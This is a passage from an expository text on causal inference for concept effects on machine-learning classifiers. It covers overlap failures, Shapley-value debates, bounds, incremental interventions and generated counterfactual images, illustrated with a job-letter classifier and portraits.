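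The objection applies fully when an analyst adjusts for the network's internal summary. Gui and Veitch adjust only for the two predicted outcomes, which could in principle contain too little information to identify the concept even if the internal summary contains enough. But overlap was still poor when Neubrander and colleagues tested the method on simulated outcomes for Amazon reviews of health products. Only 2 to 6 per cent of the test documents had estimated propensities between 0.1 and 0.9.

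A summary learned from the outcome alone can discard too much. Neubrander and colleagues also tested TextCause, an earlier method that they describe as not being trained to predict the concept. With a yes-or-no outcome and weak confounding, its bias was 0.153, about the same as the 0.151 of the unadjusted difference. They think its summary did not retain the confounders. This is not a direct test of Imai and Nakamura's method, which takes its summary from the language model that produced the text, but it shows that discarding too much is a real danger, as is retaining too much.

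Neubrander and colleagues propose removing the words that define the concept before the network learns its summary. Removing the verbs from "I loved this book" and "I hated this movie" takes away the direct evidence of sentiment but leaves the product type, which may be a confounder. They prove that removing the words preserves overlap if the remaining text contains no further information about the concept once the true confounders are known. The propensities then stay within the same limits as those given the true confounders.

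They checked this with simulated documents, which they summarised by the share of words on each topic. With the full summary, 99.98 per cent of documents had propensities below 0.1 or above 0.9. After deletion, 1.7 per cent did. When they weighted documents by their propensities, the bias fell from 0.090 to 0.009 for a true effect of 0.5.

Erasing everything in the summary that predicts the concept also erases the confounders, because confounders predict the concept by definition. In the job letters, style predicts leadership, so a summary without any trace of leadership could not distinguish formal letters from informal ones. Neubrander and colleagues tried LEACE, a technique that removes all linear information about a concept. Almost no propensities were extreme afterwards, but the bias was 0.110, the same as with no adjustment.

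Deletion loses the context and position of the removed words, so for language models Neubrander and colleagues replace the words with a blank marker. This works poorly for a concept that is either present or absent. For example, letters about leadership would contain markers and other letters would not, so the markers would reveal the concept. Neubrander and colleagues reduce this problem by training the network on the masked text but computing the final summaries from the original text. This no longer guarantees overlap, though in the Amazon test 87 to 98 per cent of propensities stayed between 0.1 and 0.9. The method had the lowest mean squared error in three of the four settings.

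For the job classifier, an analyst would delete the leadership passages, summarise what remains and adjust the scores of the complete letters for that summary. This requires a full list of the wordings that express leadership. If the list omits "captain of the chess club", the summary can still identify the letters that contain it. Deletion may also remove information about a confounder, as when a deleted job title indicates the applicant's profession.

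Neubrander and colleagues used masking to test whether hedging (cautious wording) affected the chance of a timely response in 8,000 complaints to the same financial regulator. The unadjusted difference was −0.033, and the masked estimate was −0.006, with an interval from −0.035 to 0.023. Gui and Veitch's method also showed no clear effect, but 29 per cent of its propensities fell outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. This result does not contradict the earlier estimate of 0.200, which was for politeness rather than hedging.

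### Measuring what a summary loses

An analyst with several possible summaries needs a way to compare them. Lin and colleagues provide one in their work on isolated effects. Let S be the summary of everything except the concept, and g(C, S) the best prediction of the outcome from the concept and the summary. Their fidelity measure is the average squared error of this prediction:

σ² = E[(f(X) − g(C, S))²]

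Their overlap measure uses the weights that balance the two groups. When the target is the average over all inputs, an input with the concept has weight 1/P(C=1 | S) and an input without it has weight −1/P(C=0 | S). The measure is the average squared weight:

ν² = E[weight²]

Smaller values of σ² and ν² are better. A more detailed summary usually lowers σ² because it helps predict the score, but raises ν² because it helps predict the concept.

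The two measures limit the bias from whatever the summary omits, known as omitted-variable bias:

|bias| ≤ σ · ν · k₁ · k₂

Here k₁ measures how much the omitted language would improve the prediction of the outcome, and k₂ how much it would change the weights. The analyst knows neither, so has to judge which values are plausible. Lin and colleagues define the robustness value as the size of the estimate divided by σν. If k₁k₂ is below this value, the omitted language cannot change the sign of the effect.

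Suppose the estimated effect is 0.12 and σ² is 0.04, so σ is 0.2. If every propensity is 0.5, every weight is 2 or −2 and ν² is 4. The robustness value is then 0.12 / (0.2 × 2) = 0.30. If the propensities are all 0.99 or 0.01, ν² is about 101 and the robustness value falls to 0.06. With k₁ and k₂ both equal to 0.5, the effect lies between 0.02 and 0.22 when the propensities are 0.5, and between −0.38 and 0.62 when they are 0.99 or 0.01. A more detailed summary would have to reduce σ² from 0.04 to about 0.0016 to restore a robustness value of 0.30 with the extreme propensities.

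A fixed classifier's scores do not vary from reader to reader, so all of σ² comes from omitted language. Taken together, that language would predict the score perfectly, so k₁ equals 1 and the analyst has to judge only k₂.

An estimate can be wrong even when its robustness value looks reassuring. For the classifier that gives higher scores for famous employers and does not use leadership, adjusting for style gave an effect of 0.1, but the true effect was 0. Here σ² is 0.0075 and ν² is about 11.1, so the robustness value is 0.35, higher than the 0.30 above. But the famous employers account for all the remaining error, and k₂ is 0.99. The bound therefore allows a bias of up to 0.28, and the range of possible effects includes 0.

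Lin and colleagues tested the measures on Amazon reviews with a simulated number of "helpful" votes that depended on 10 categories of words. They estimated the effect of one category at a time while adjusting for between two and nine of the others. When the votes were a linear function of the categories, adding categories beyond the first five brought the estimates closer to the truth. Fidelity improved and the robustness value rose, so the extra categories were worth including even though overlap generally worsened.

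In the nonlinear version, the result for internet slang was different. The robustness value stayed level up to six adjustment categories and then fell sharply, just as the estimate began to move away from the true effect. When Lin and colleagues added the last category, ν² rose steeply. An analyst who did not know the true effect could therefore have used the robustness value as some warning that the summary had become too detailed.

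Results from real text were less clear. Lin and colleagues used Reddit posts to compare two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, by whether users lost more than 5 per cent of their body weight. They used a clinical trial result as the benchmark and tried many summaries of the text, from counts of word categories to embeddings (lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text). All the 95 per cent intervals included both the trial result and zero.

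The MPNet embedding had by far the worst overlap. Embeddings of the same length from two other models did better, so length alone does not explain the problem. Overlap was probably poor partly because the researchers summarised the whole post, and the posts mention the drug. Compressing the MPNet embedding to 200 numbers improved overlap with little loss of fidelity and moved the estimate inside the trial's confidence interval.

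Some estimates of ν² were negative, which is impossible for an average of squares. Lin and colleagues attribute these to noise, but warn that a negative value can also indicate a severe overlap violation. Nor were the estimates with the highest robustness values reliably the most accurate. Of the two summaries with the highest values, the one that combined word categories with a language model came closest to the trial result, but the other, seven attributes that GPT-3.5 extracted from the posts, gave too small an effect. The second-closest estimate came from an embedding with a middling robustness value.

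To judge whether a robustness value is high enough, Lin and colleagues remove information they know to be relevant and calculate the resulting k₁ and k₂. For their most accurate summary, they left out categories such as exercise and healing one at a time. They also masked the drug names, body weights and words like "gain" and "loss" in the posts. Masking caused a much larger loss than leaving out any single category, but even a loss of that size would not have reversed the sign of the estimated effect. The calculation covers only bias from omitted language. Sampling error was still large enough for the confidence interval to include zero.

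## Handling concept combinations that the data do not contain

A coarser summary restores overlap only if overlap failed because the original summary was too detailed. For example, if no informal letter in the collection mentions leadership, overlap fails even when style is the only adjustment variable.

### Why a combination is missing

Some combinations are logically impossible, such as an applicant who is both employed and unemployed. Neither a larger sample nor an edit can produce one, so the analyst has to merge the two concepts.

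Other combinations are possible, but the process behind the data never produces them. If applicants use a careers website that offers a leadership section only in its formal template, the data will contain no informal letters about leadership, even though people could write them. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, call this a failure of deterministic positivity ("positivity" is the epidemiologists' word for overlap). Their example is the average effect of pregnancy on cardiovascular health among everyone in the United States, many of whom cannot become pregnant.

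A combination can also be missing by chance. In a small table of data from Zivich and colleagues, all 15 people in one group received the treatment. The group could come from a population in which such people always receive the treatment, or from one in which 1 per cent of them don't. In the second case, 86 per cent of samples of 15 would contain no untreated person, so such a sample would be the normal result, although Zivich and colleagues call it unlucky. Telling which population is the right one requires knowledge of how people come to be treated.

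Larger samples help, but they cannot prove that a combination never occurs. If none of 1,000 informal letters mentions leadership, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such letters do. Zivich and colleagues also discuss penicillin for patients with a known allergy. Doctors sometimes prescribe it by mistake, so the probability is not exactly zero, but a researcher may still decide to treat it as zero.

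How to handle a missing combination depends on why it is missing. If it is missing by chance, more data will usually fill the gap eventually, and a statistical model can fill it sooner by using data from similar groups. However, even a flexible model adds an assumption of its own. Zivich and colleagues estimated propensities for their table with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. When each final branch of a tree had to contain at least 10 people, the estimates were close to those from a simple regression. With a minimum of 5, the forest could return a probability of zero, which the calculation then had to divide by.

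The analyst can also write a letter with the missing combination, such as an informal letter about leadership, and have the classifier score it. If such letters exist but are absent from the sample, writing one amounts to collecting more data, provided that it resembles the real ones. If the process that generates the letters never produces this combination, researchers disagree about what the score means.

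### Two classifiers with the same scores and different effects

Suppose that leadership and formal style always coincide, so that every letter has both or neither. Compare two classifiers:

classifier A: score = 0.2 + 0.1C + 0.6Z

classifier B: score = 0.2 + 0.7C

Classifiers A and B both give 0.9 to a letter with both properties and 0.2 to a letter with neither. The data contain no other letters, so A and B agree on every observed input. But with style held fixed, the effect of leadership is 0.1 for A and 0.7 for B. Any method that uses only the letters, their labels and their scores must return the same answer for both classifiers, so it is wrong about at least one of them. The effect is therefore not identified, however large the sample.

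Many other classifiers share these scores. C − Z is 0 for every real letter, so adding any multiple of it to a classifier leaves the observed scores unchanged. Adding 0.6(C − Z) to A gives B. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make the same argument in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* for any set of inputs that obey constraints. These inputs form the data manifold, and many functions can agree everywhere on it while differing elsewhere.

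To see how little the data settle, let s be the unknown score of an informal letter that mentions leadership and t the unknown score of a formal letter that doesn't. If half the letters are formal, the effect is

0.5 × (0.9 − t) + 0.5 × (s − 0.2)

Since s and t can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the effect can lie anywhere between −0.15 and 0.85.

Some kinds of concept effect can be calculated despite the gap. If deciding to write about leadership makes applicants write formally, the propagated effect is 0.7 for both classifiers, because changing leadership also changes style. Calculating this effect does not require the score of an informal letter about leadership. If style influences leadership instead, changing leadership does not change style, and the effect is again 0.1 or 0.7, depending on the classifier.

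One informal letter that mentions leadership is enough to tell A from B, since A scores it 0.3 and B scores it 0.9. But this letter is off-distribution, meaning that the process does not produce letters like it. If the classifier's training data also lacked such letters, that data did not favour A over B either. Whether the network became A or B then depended on its design, its random starting point and the details of its training.

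### What a score on an unrealistic input shows

Most of the dispute about such queries concerns Shapley values, a popular way to explain a single prediction. Each feature of the input gets a share of the difference between the input's score and the average score. To compute the shares, the method reveals the features one at a time, records how the expected score changes at each step, and averages these changes over all possible orders.

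At each step, the method has to fill in the features it has not yet revealed. Interventional Shapley values draw them from the data as a whole, whatever the revealed features are, so they can create combinations that never occur. Conditional Shapley values avoid this by drawing them only from inputs that match the revealed features.

A formal letter about leadership receives a score of 0.9, which is 0.35 above the average of 0.55. The interventional method attributes 0.05 of this difference to leadership and 0.30 to style for classifier A, but all 0.35 to leadership for classifier B. The conditional method attributes 0.175 to each property for both classifiers, because it uses only scores on which A and B agree.

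Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version. In their main example, two features always have the same value, and a program returns the first. The conditional method gives half the credit to the second feature, although the program never uses it. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output however the corresponding properties are related in the world, because someone can always feed in other values. An analyst who changes one input and leaves the rest alone therefore needs no causal knowledge of the world.

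Their experiments support this view, but only for linear functions, chosen because each feature's true contribution is known. In simulated data and in smartphone recordings of people's movements, conditional values were further from those true contributions. But a linear function behaves the same way everywhere, so these experiments could not have detected harm from unrealistic inputs.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, found such harm with more flexible models. They studied a method that shuffles one feature's values among the inputs and measures how much accuracy falls. If a model's features include sex and pregnancy, shuffling either one produces pregnant men. In their simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, and two of the features had a correlation of 0.9. Linear models ranked the features correctly, but random forests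 and neural networks ranked the two correlated features above three others with the same true weight of 1, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2.

A smaller simulation shows why the error occurs. Only the first of two correlated features affected the outcome, so the predictions should not have changed with the second. Where there were data, the random forests' predictions changed little with the second feature. In the empty corners, where one feature was high and the other low, each tree used an average from one end of the data or the other, so the predictions changed with the second feature. The predictions of neural networks trained on repeated samples varied much more in those corners than near the data.

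*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeated the ten-feature test and found that shuffling inflated the importance scores of correlated features for random forests, while the scores for neural networks and linear models stayed close to those for independent features. The size of the problem therefore depends on the model. Restricting the shuffling to plausible values lowered the scores, but Hooker and Mentch note that such restrictions understate the importance of correlated features relative to their true weights. If two features always coincide, no plausible shuffle can change either of them alone, so both look unimportant.

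These simulations test whether the explanation recovers the process that generated the outcomes, whereas an auditor of a fixed classifier wants to know how the classifier behaves. If, in a region with no data, a random forest's predictions change with a feature that is irrelevant to the outcomes, that change is part of the forest's behavior, although it affects nobody until an input from that region arrives.

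Frye and colleagues argue that interventional values can hide bias. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5 per cent of the data, but its interventional value for sex fell to zero. The conditional values for the two networks were similar.

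To apply their general recipe to the letters, a vendor whose classifier is B could simply replace C with Z in the formula, giving 0.2 + 0.7Z. Every real letter would keep its score, but the effect of leadership with style held fixed would fall from 0.7 to 0. Frye and colleagues regard the old and new classifiers as equally biased because each real applicant gets the same score from both. The zero is still the correct answer to the narrower question of what happens when one adds leadership to a letter and changes nothing else. An auditor who reports it should also report the raw difference in scores, which is still 0.7, so that nobody takes the zero to mean that leaders and others receive similar scores.

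In another of their experiments, the explanation has to capture the relation between features. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each, which were noisy readings of one hidden yes-or-no value. In 1 per cent of the points, the first five features took the opposite value, and a program learned to identify these outliers perfectly. The interventional method failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of cases when there was little noise and in two thirds when there was the most, because mixing values from different points created new outliers. The conditional method made far fewer errors.

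Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right method depends on the purpose. For a model that predicts whether borrowers will default, they changed hypothetical applicants' features to the average one by one, starting with those each method ranked most important. Predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking found more of the 40. The model had used a few genes from each correlated group, and the conditional method spread the credit to the others.

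The loan result is less independent than it looks, because the test changes features one at a time and ignores their correlations, as interventional values do. But the distinction is sound. An auditor who asks whether the classifier itself rewards leadership is asking about the model, and the conditional method cannot answer that question because it returns the same credits for A and B.

User preferences do not settle the dispute either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of Shapley values, including conditional ones, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. No version made reviewers more accurate than they were without explanations, but the explanations made them more confident. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still describes how to fill in missing features as often the most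 consequential choice in these methods.

In the letters example, an off-distribution query matters in practice only if letters like the one queried could arrive later. If the careers website adds a leadership section to its informal template next year, A will give the applicants who use it 0.3 and B will give them 0.9, as the query would have predicted. If the website never changes, the difference between A and B will not affect any decision.

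Text also poses a problem that the debate about Shapley values mostly avoids. An analyst can overwrite one column in a table of loan data, but a letter has no leadership column, so the analyst has to write an informal passage about leadership without a real one to imitate. Writing many versions is safer. If 50 different passages all score close to 0.3, the classifier probably behaves like A. If their scores range from 0.1 to 0.9, any one score is poor evidence about the effect.

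### Photographs with the wrong texture

In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and surface texture nearly always indicate the same class, so an image classifier's accuracy on those photographs does not show which of the two it uses. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. Their results popularised the view that standard image classifiers rely mainly on texture.

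*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) describes the design. The test has 1,280 images, built from 160 pictures that supply shapes and 48 that supply textures, across 16 categories. These could form 7,680 pairs, so the test uses only a sixth of them, and it uses some source pictures more often than others. The measure of shape bias is

number of shape answers / (number of shape answers + number of texture answers)

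Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers, so it excludes answers that match neither. A classifier that gives 200 shape answers, 300 texture answers and 780 answers that match neither has a shape bias of 0.4, and so does one that gives 512 shape answers and 768 texture answers. The score therefore does not show whether unrealistic images confuse the first classifier.

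*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the images do not isolate shape from texture. The texture also carries colour and pieces of outline from its source picture, and it covers much more of the image than the shape does. A classifier might therefore choose the texture's category because the image contains more evidence for that category, not because the classifier is biased towards texture. This objection would apply even if classifiers handled unusual images perfectly. Such faults are harder to notice in off-distribution images, because there is no real cat with elephant skin to compare the images with.

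### Effects that the data can still support

An analyst can avoid relying on unrealistic inputs by changing the question. Suppose 20 per cent of applications are text messages, which are too short to mention leadership, and the classifier gives a larger bonus for leadership to informal letters than to formal ones.

| Kind of application | Share of all applications | Share that mention leadership | Score with leadership | Score without |
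|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal letter | 50% | 80% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Informal letter | 30% | 20% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Text message | 20% | 0% | Unknown | 0.1 |

If the kind of application is the only thing to adjust for, the average effect over all applications is 0.11 (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2) plus 0.2 times the unknown effect in text messages.

Leaving out the text messages restricts the population to letters and gives an average effect of 0.11 / 0.8 = 0.138. This restriction is acceptable here because letters are a clearly defined group. The restriction is harder to interpret if the analyst instead trims inputs with extreme propensities. Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incremental causal effects* that the population then depends on the sample and on the model used to estimate the propensities.

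They also describe a version that keeps every application in the population. The intervention adds leadership to letters, removes it from letters for the comparison, and leaves text messages as they are. The average score across all applications differs by 0.11. Both numbers are correct, so a report has to state whether the denominator includes the unchanged applications.

**Averaging only over inputs that have the concept** makes the missing combination irrelevant, because only letters mention leadership and both kinds of letter also occur without it. Of the letters that mention leadership, 87 per cent are formal, and the average effect is 0.113. This average is again useful for deciding whether to delete leadership passages, but it does not help someone who is about to apply by text message. The method also fails when the data lack comparable inputs without the concept, for example if every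 applicant for a senior post mentions leadership.

**Shifting propensities.** Instead of making everyone mention leadership, the analyst can ask what would happen if everyone became somewhat more likely to do so. *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions* (2017) proposed multiplying the odds of treatment by a chosen number δ. If the propensity is π, the new one is

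q = δπ / (δπ + 1 − π)

Propensities of 0 and 1 don't change, so the calculation never requires a combination that doesn't occur. With δ = 2, the share that mentions leadership rises from 80 to 89 per cent among formal letters and from 20 to 33 per cent among informal letters, and stays the same among text messages. The average score rises by 0.0124. Since 8.4 per cent of applications gain a mention of leadership, this comes to 0.147 per application that gains one.

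That figure is higher than the others because the shift adds mentions to a larger share of informal letters than of formal ones. It suits a question about a campaign that encourages applicants to mention leadership, if the campaign would change the odds of a mention in roughly this way. It is less useful to an auditor because it depends on how applicants currently write. The 2017 paper acknowledges that such effects will often be more descriptive than prescriptive.

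Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, propose a check to help with these choices. For each observation, it indicates how well the data support the effect that the analyst wants to estimate. The analyst can use this to see where to expect bias and how to change the question.

**Screening by density.** An analyst can still edit inputs but keep only the edits that look like real data. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) applies this idea to Shapley values. The method sets one feature at a time but ignores the classifier's output outside a chosen region, such as the region where data are dense. A second model is trained to recognise which inputs fall inside that region. This protects the explanation against a vendor who alters the classifier's behaviour only on inputs that never occur.

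The result then depends on the second model and its threshold. If the analyst adds leadership to all the text messages, the ones that pass are likely to be the longest, and their average effect may not hold for the rest. A screen can also miss an unusual combination, because a letter's informal sentences and its sentence about leadership may each look ordinary even though no real letter contains both. A lenient screen would accept this letter, but a screen strict enough to reject it would remove the input that separates A from B.

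The analyst could make an assumption about how the classifier behaves, such as that leadership has the same effect in text messages as in informal letters. The overall effect would then be 0.11 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.15. If the true effect in text messages is 0.5, the correct answer is 0.21, and the analyst could not detect the error from the data. Bonvini and colleagues describe this kind of extrapolation as exchanging high variance for high bias.

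Cai and colleagues work out exactly when assumptions can replace overlap. Whenever two accounts of the data that the assumptions allow give different average outcomes under treatment, they must also differ in something observable, either the distribution of the adjustment variables or the recorded outcomes. Classifiers A and B do not meet this condition when leadership and style always coincide. If the analyst knows that the classifier is additive and that style adds 0.6, B is ruled out and the effect must be 0.1.

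Such an assumption can be reasonable in other fields. When a school gives a scholarship to everyone above a certain mark, no mark occurs both with and without the scholarship. Economists still estimate the scholarship's effect by assuming a regular relation between marks and later outcomes. Hooker and Mentch's simulation, in which responses varied between networks, suggests that neural networks do not respond to unfamiliar combinations with this kind of regularity.

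**Bounds.** The last possibility is to keep the original question and report a range. The classifier's score cannot be below 0 or above 1, so text messages that mention leadership would score between 0 and 1 on average. They score 0.1 without it, and the effect among them therefore lies between −0.1 and 0.9. Over all applications, the effect is between

0.11 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = 0.09

0.11 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.29

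The range is 0.2 wide, which is the share of applications without a counterpart. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) proves this in general for outcomes between 0 and 1. Its bounds require consistency and ignorability, but not overlap.

Here the analyst can conclude that leadership raises the average score without knowing its effect in text messages. Bounds that allow for arbitrary hidden confounding, like the range from −0.21 to 0.79 in the earlier example, always include zero. The bounds for missing overlap can exclude zero if the gap is small compared with the effect elsewhere. If text messages scored 0.6 without leadership, however, the range would be from −0.01 to 0.19, which includes zero. If the analyst assumes that leadership never lowers a score, the range in the original example narrows to between 0.11 and 0.29.

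Susmann and colleagues also apply the bounds to combinations that are rare. If 1 per cent of 300 informal letters mentioned leadership, the average score for that combination would come from only three letters. The analyst can set a threshold above 0.01 for this share and treat the average as unknown, which widens the bounds but removes a very noisy estimate. In simulations with rare combinations, this approach's intervals were shorter than those from conventional estimates and contained the true effect more often.

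When leadership and formal style always coincide, few of these methods help. Restricting the population leaves no letters, and no letter that mentions leadership can be matched to one in the same style that doesn't. Every propensity is 0 or 1, so multiplying the odds changes nothing. The bounds run from −0.15 to 0.85, a width of 1. To learn more about the effect with style held fixed, the analyst must make an assumption about the classifier or write new letters and score them.

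## Using generated images as counterfactuals

For photographs, an image generator can supply inputs that the data lack. To measure how glasses affect a classifier's score, an analyst can generate pairs of portraits that differ only in the glasses and, for each pair, subtract the score without glasses from the score with them. The average difference over many pairs is the concept effect, so the analyst needs no adjustment formula.

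Suppose the employer also scores applicants' portraits, using the same rule as for the letters:

score = 0.2 + 0.1C + 0.6Z

C is now 1 if the applicant wears glasses, and Z is 1 if the applicant wears a suit. Of the applicants with glasses, 80 per cent wear a suit, compared with 20 per cent of those without glasses. The raw difference is again 0.46, and the effect of glasses with clothing held fixed is 0.1.

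The estimate will be 0.1 only if the generator adds glasses without also adding suits. If adding glasses also adds a suit to an extra 30 per cent of the portraits, the estimate is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.28. The generator must also leave the rest of the picture, such as pose and lighting, unchanged. Random changes in these mostly average out over many pairs, but systematic ones do not. The pictures must also be realistic enough for the classifier to respond to them as it would to photographs.

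These requirements replace ignorability and overlap, but they are no easier to guarantee, because the generator usually learns from the same portraits, in which glasses and suits are correlated.

### Two ways to make a pair

Goyal and colleagues used a variational autoencoder whose encoder and decoder also receive the concept label and the class label, L. Their decoder method starts from random latent variables z. It decodes the same z twice, with the concept present and absent, and compares the scores:

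f(decoder(z, L, 1)) − f(decoder(z, L, 0))

The estimate is the average over many draws of z. Both pictures are artificial, so this method gives no answer for a particular photograph.

Their encoder method starts from a real photograph. The encoder infers which latent values could have produced it, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from one of these with the concept flipped. The analyst compares the classifier's scores for the original and edited versions. One classifier was trained on photographs in which 95 per cent of the women and 5 per cent of the men wore glasses. Removing the glasses from a portrait lowered its probability of "woman" from 0.88 to 0.40. For a classifier trained with shares of 60 and 40 per cent, the same edit to another portrait lowered the probability only from 0.94 to 0.92.

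Comparing a real picture with a generated one can bias the measured effect if the generator also blurs the picture. Suppose glasses raise the score by 0.1 and blurring lowers the score of every generated portrait by 0.05. For applicants without glasses, the generated picture is the one with glasses, so the measured effect is 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. For applicants with glasses, the generated picture is the one without, so the measured effect is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. If 80 per cent of the applicants have no glasses, the average is 0.07 instead of 0.1. The analyst can avoid this error by also regenerating the original with the concept unchanged and comparing the two generated pictures, provided that blurring affects both scores equally.

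### Tests against known effects

Goyal and colleagues tested both methods on their coloured bars, the bathroom and shower photographs with a pasted object, and CelebA portraits. The percentages below give the share of each class's training images that had the concept.

| Concept and its share in the two classes | Reference effect | Decoder method | Encoder method | Raw difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
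| Red bar, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Red bar, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object, 99% and 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 | 0.490 |
| Pasted object, 99% and 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 |
| Blond hair, 99% and 50% | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.174 | 0.376 |
| Blond hair, 99% and 1% | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 | 0.752 |

The decoder method came within about 0.06 of the reference in every row, while the raw difference was between 0.15 and 0.42 too high. The encoder method missed nearly all of the effect in the first row and about half of it in two others. Goyal and colleagues do not explain why. The latent variables may have stored the bar's colour. The decoder could then have used that colour instead of the flipped label, producing an edited bar that looked much like the original.

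Both methods did well on coloured digits. With the strongest bias, the true effect was 0.094. The decoder method estimated 0.097 and the encoder method 0.099, while the raw difference was 0.154. Estimates from an autoencoder with convolutional layers, which suit images, were 8 to 49 per cent closer to the truth than those from a simpler autoencoder.

The blond hair results are weaker evidence because the true effect was not known. Goyal and colleagues took their reference from StarGAN, another image generator, which they used to change the hair colour in the test photographs. The last two rows therefore show how closely the results from two generators match. If both generators had changed the makeup along with the hair, their results could have matched and still been wrong. The encoder method may have matched StarGAN more closely partly because it edited the same photographs, while the decoder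 method generated new faces.

There is a simple reason why the decoder method could succeed on the bars and pasted objects. Suppose the decoder learns perfectly, so that its pictures for each class and concept value have the same distribution as the real ones. Averaging over z then gives E[f(X) | C=c, L], and the decoder method returns

E[f(X) | C=1, L] − E[f(X) | C=0, L]

averaged over the classes. This is the backdoor formula with the class label as the only adjustment variable. It is enough for the bars because Goyal and colleagues chose the colours according to the class alone.

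For the applicants' portraits, though, a perfect generator that receives only the label for glasses would also reproduce the suits that go with them, so the estimate would be the raw 0.46. Making its pictures more faithful to the data would not help. The generator also needs a label for suits or a substitute, such as the learned summary in UnCoVAEr. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a generator asked for bicycles may also draw cars.

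### A concept that must matter and one that must not

Since analysts rarely know the true effect, Goyal and colleagues propose two checks on the generator. The first is a positive control, which measures the effect of something that must matter. They use the class label, because changing a 3 into a 7 should greatly change the output of a good digit classifier. They average the absolute change across the ten class probabilities. The maximum is 0.2, because two of the ten probabilities change by 1 when all the probability moves from one digit to another. They measured 0.152.

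The second check is a negative control, where the true effect is zero. Goyal and colleagues randomly gave each digit image one of two dummy labels, with equal probability, and measured the label's effect as if it were a concept. They estimated an effect of 0.003.

If changing the digit barely moved the score, the generator would fail the test and would probably be too weak to change a colour reliably either. But passing proves little about a concept that is correlated with others. The dummy label is unrelated to everything else in the images, so the generator doesn't have to separate it from anything.

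The generator that adds suits along with glasses could pass both checks. Changing the suit would move the score by 0.6, as it should, and changing a dummy label would not move it. Yet the estimated effect of glasses would be 0.28 instead of 0.1. A generator that ignored the label for glasses could also pass, and its estimate would be 0.

For a more demanding check, the analyst can look for side effects directly by running each pair of portraits through a suit detector. If the share of portraits with suits rises by 30 percentage points when the generator adds glasses, the bias is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. *CASL* (2026) proposes a measure of this kind for diffusion models, the Editing Precision Ratio, which compares the average change in a classifier's score for the edited attribute with the changes in scores for other attributes.

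Such a measure covers only the attributes on the list. The detectors can also be wrong. For example, a suit detector trained on these portraits may have learned to respond to glasses. Inspecting a few hundred pairs by hand would reveal this error.

### What images and labels leave open

Even a generator that fits the data perfectly can give the wrong counterfactual. Pan and Bareinboim (2024) prove in *Counterfactual Image Editing* that images and their labels almost never determine how a given picture would have looked if a labelled feature had been different. Adding a causal diagram of the features does not solve the problem.

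In their main example, 40 per cent of old people and 20 per cent of young people have grey hair. The question is whether a young man without grey hair would have it if he were old. Several accounts fit the same data:

- Age affects hair colour through a separate chance event at each age. The probability that he would be grey is 0.4.
- A hidden factor determines both age and hair colour, and changing his age does nothing to his hair. The probability is 0.
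- Age affects hair colour, and everyone who is grey when young would also be grey when old. The young people who are already grey supply 20 of the 40 percentage points. The other 20 must come from the 80 per cent who are not, so the probability is 0.25.

A diagram with an arrow from age to hair rules out the second account but does not determine which of the others is correct. The probability is at most 0.5, which would require everyone who is grey when young to stop being grey when old. Pan and Bareinboim therefore give a range of 0.25 to 0.5.

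This result need not change average concept effects. If all the young men became old, 40 per cent would be grey under both the first and third accounts, so a classifier's average response would be the same, provided that nothing else differs. The choice between these two accounts does affect explanations for individuals and averages over groups selected by their present hair colour. The second account changes the overall average as well, because only 20 per cent would be grey.

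Unlabelled features can make the average effect ambiguous even when the diagram is correct, because the theorem allows them to share hidden causes with the labelled features, as in the earlier example of the famous employers. An analyst who rules out such hidden causes can still identify many average effects without knowing each person's counterfactual picture.

When the exact answer can't be determined, Pan and Bareinboim require the generator to stay within the possible range only for the features the user lists as important. They prove that any generator meets this requirement if it matches the data exactly and is consistent with the correct causal diagram. A trained network matches the data only approximately, so they also tested the one they trained.

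The tests used coloured digits, some with a blue bar across the top. Large digits were usually red, but the digit did not cause the colour. It did affect whether there was a bar. Changing a red 3 with a bar into a 6 should therefore leave it red and remove the bar with a probability of at least 0.66. Pan and Bareinboim's model stayed within this range in all four runs, and the three other methods did not. A conditional autoencoder often changed the colour. A method that changes only one feature kept the colour but also the bar.

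That last method was right when the task was to remove the bar from a green 1, because the bar affects neither the digit nor the colour. It failed on the first task because it did not propagate the change. Keeping the bar would have been correct for an auditor who wants the atomic effect of the digit.

### Assumptions that give one answer

Stronger assumptions can determine the counterfactual picture completely. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, start with an image x = g(c, u), where c stands for the labelled causes and u for everything else. They assume that u is independent of c, so there is no hidden confounding, and that g can be inverted to recover u from the image. The counterfactual for new causes c* is then

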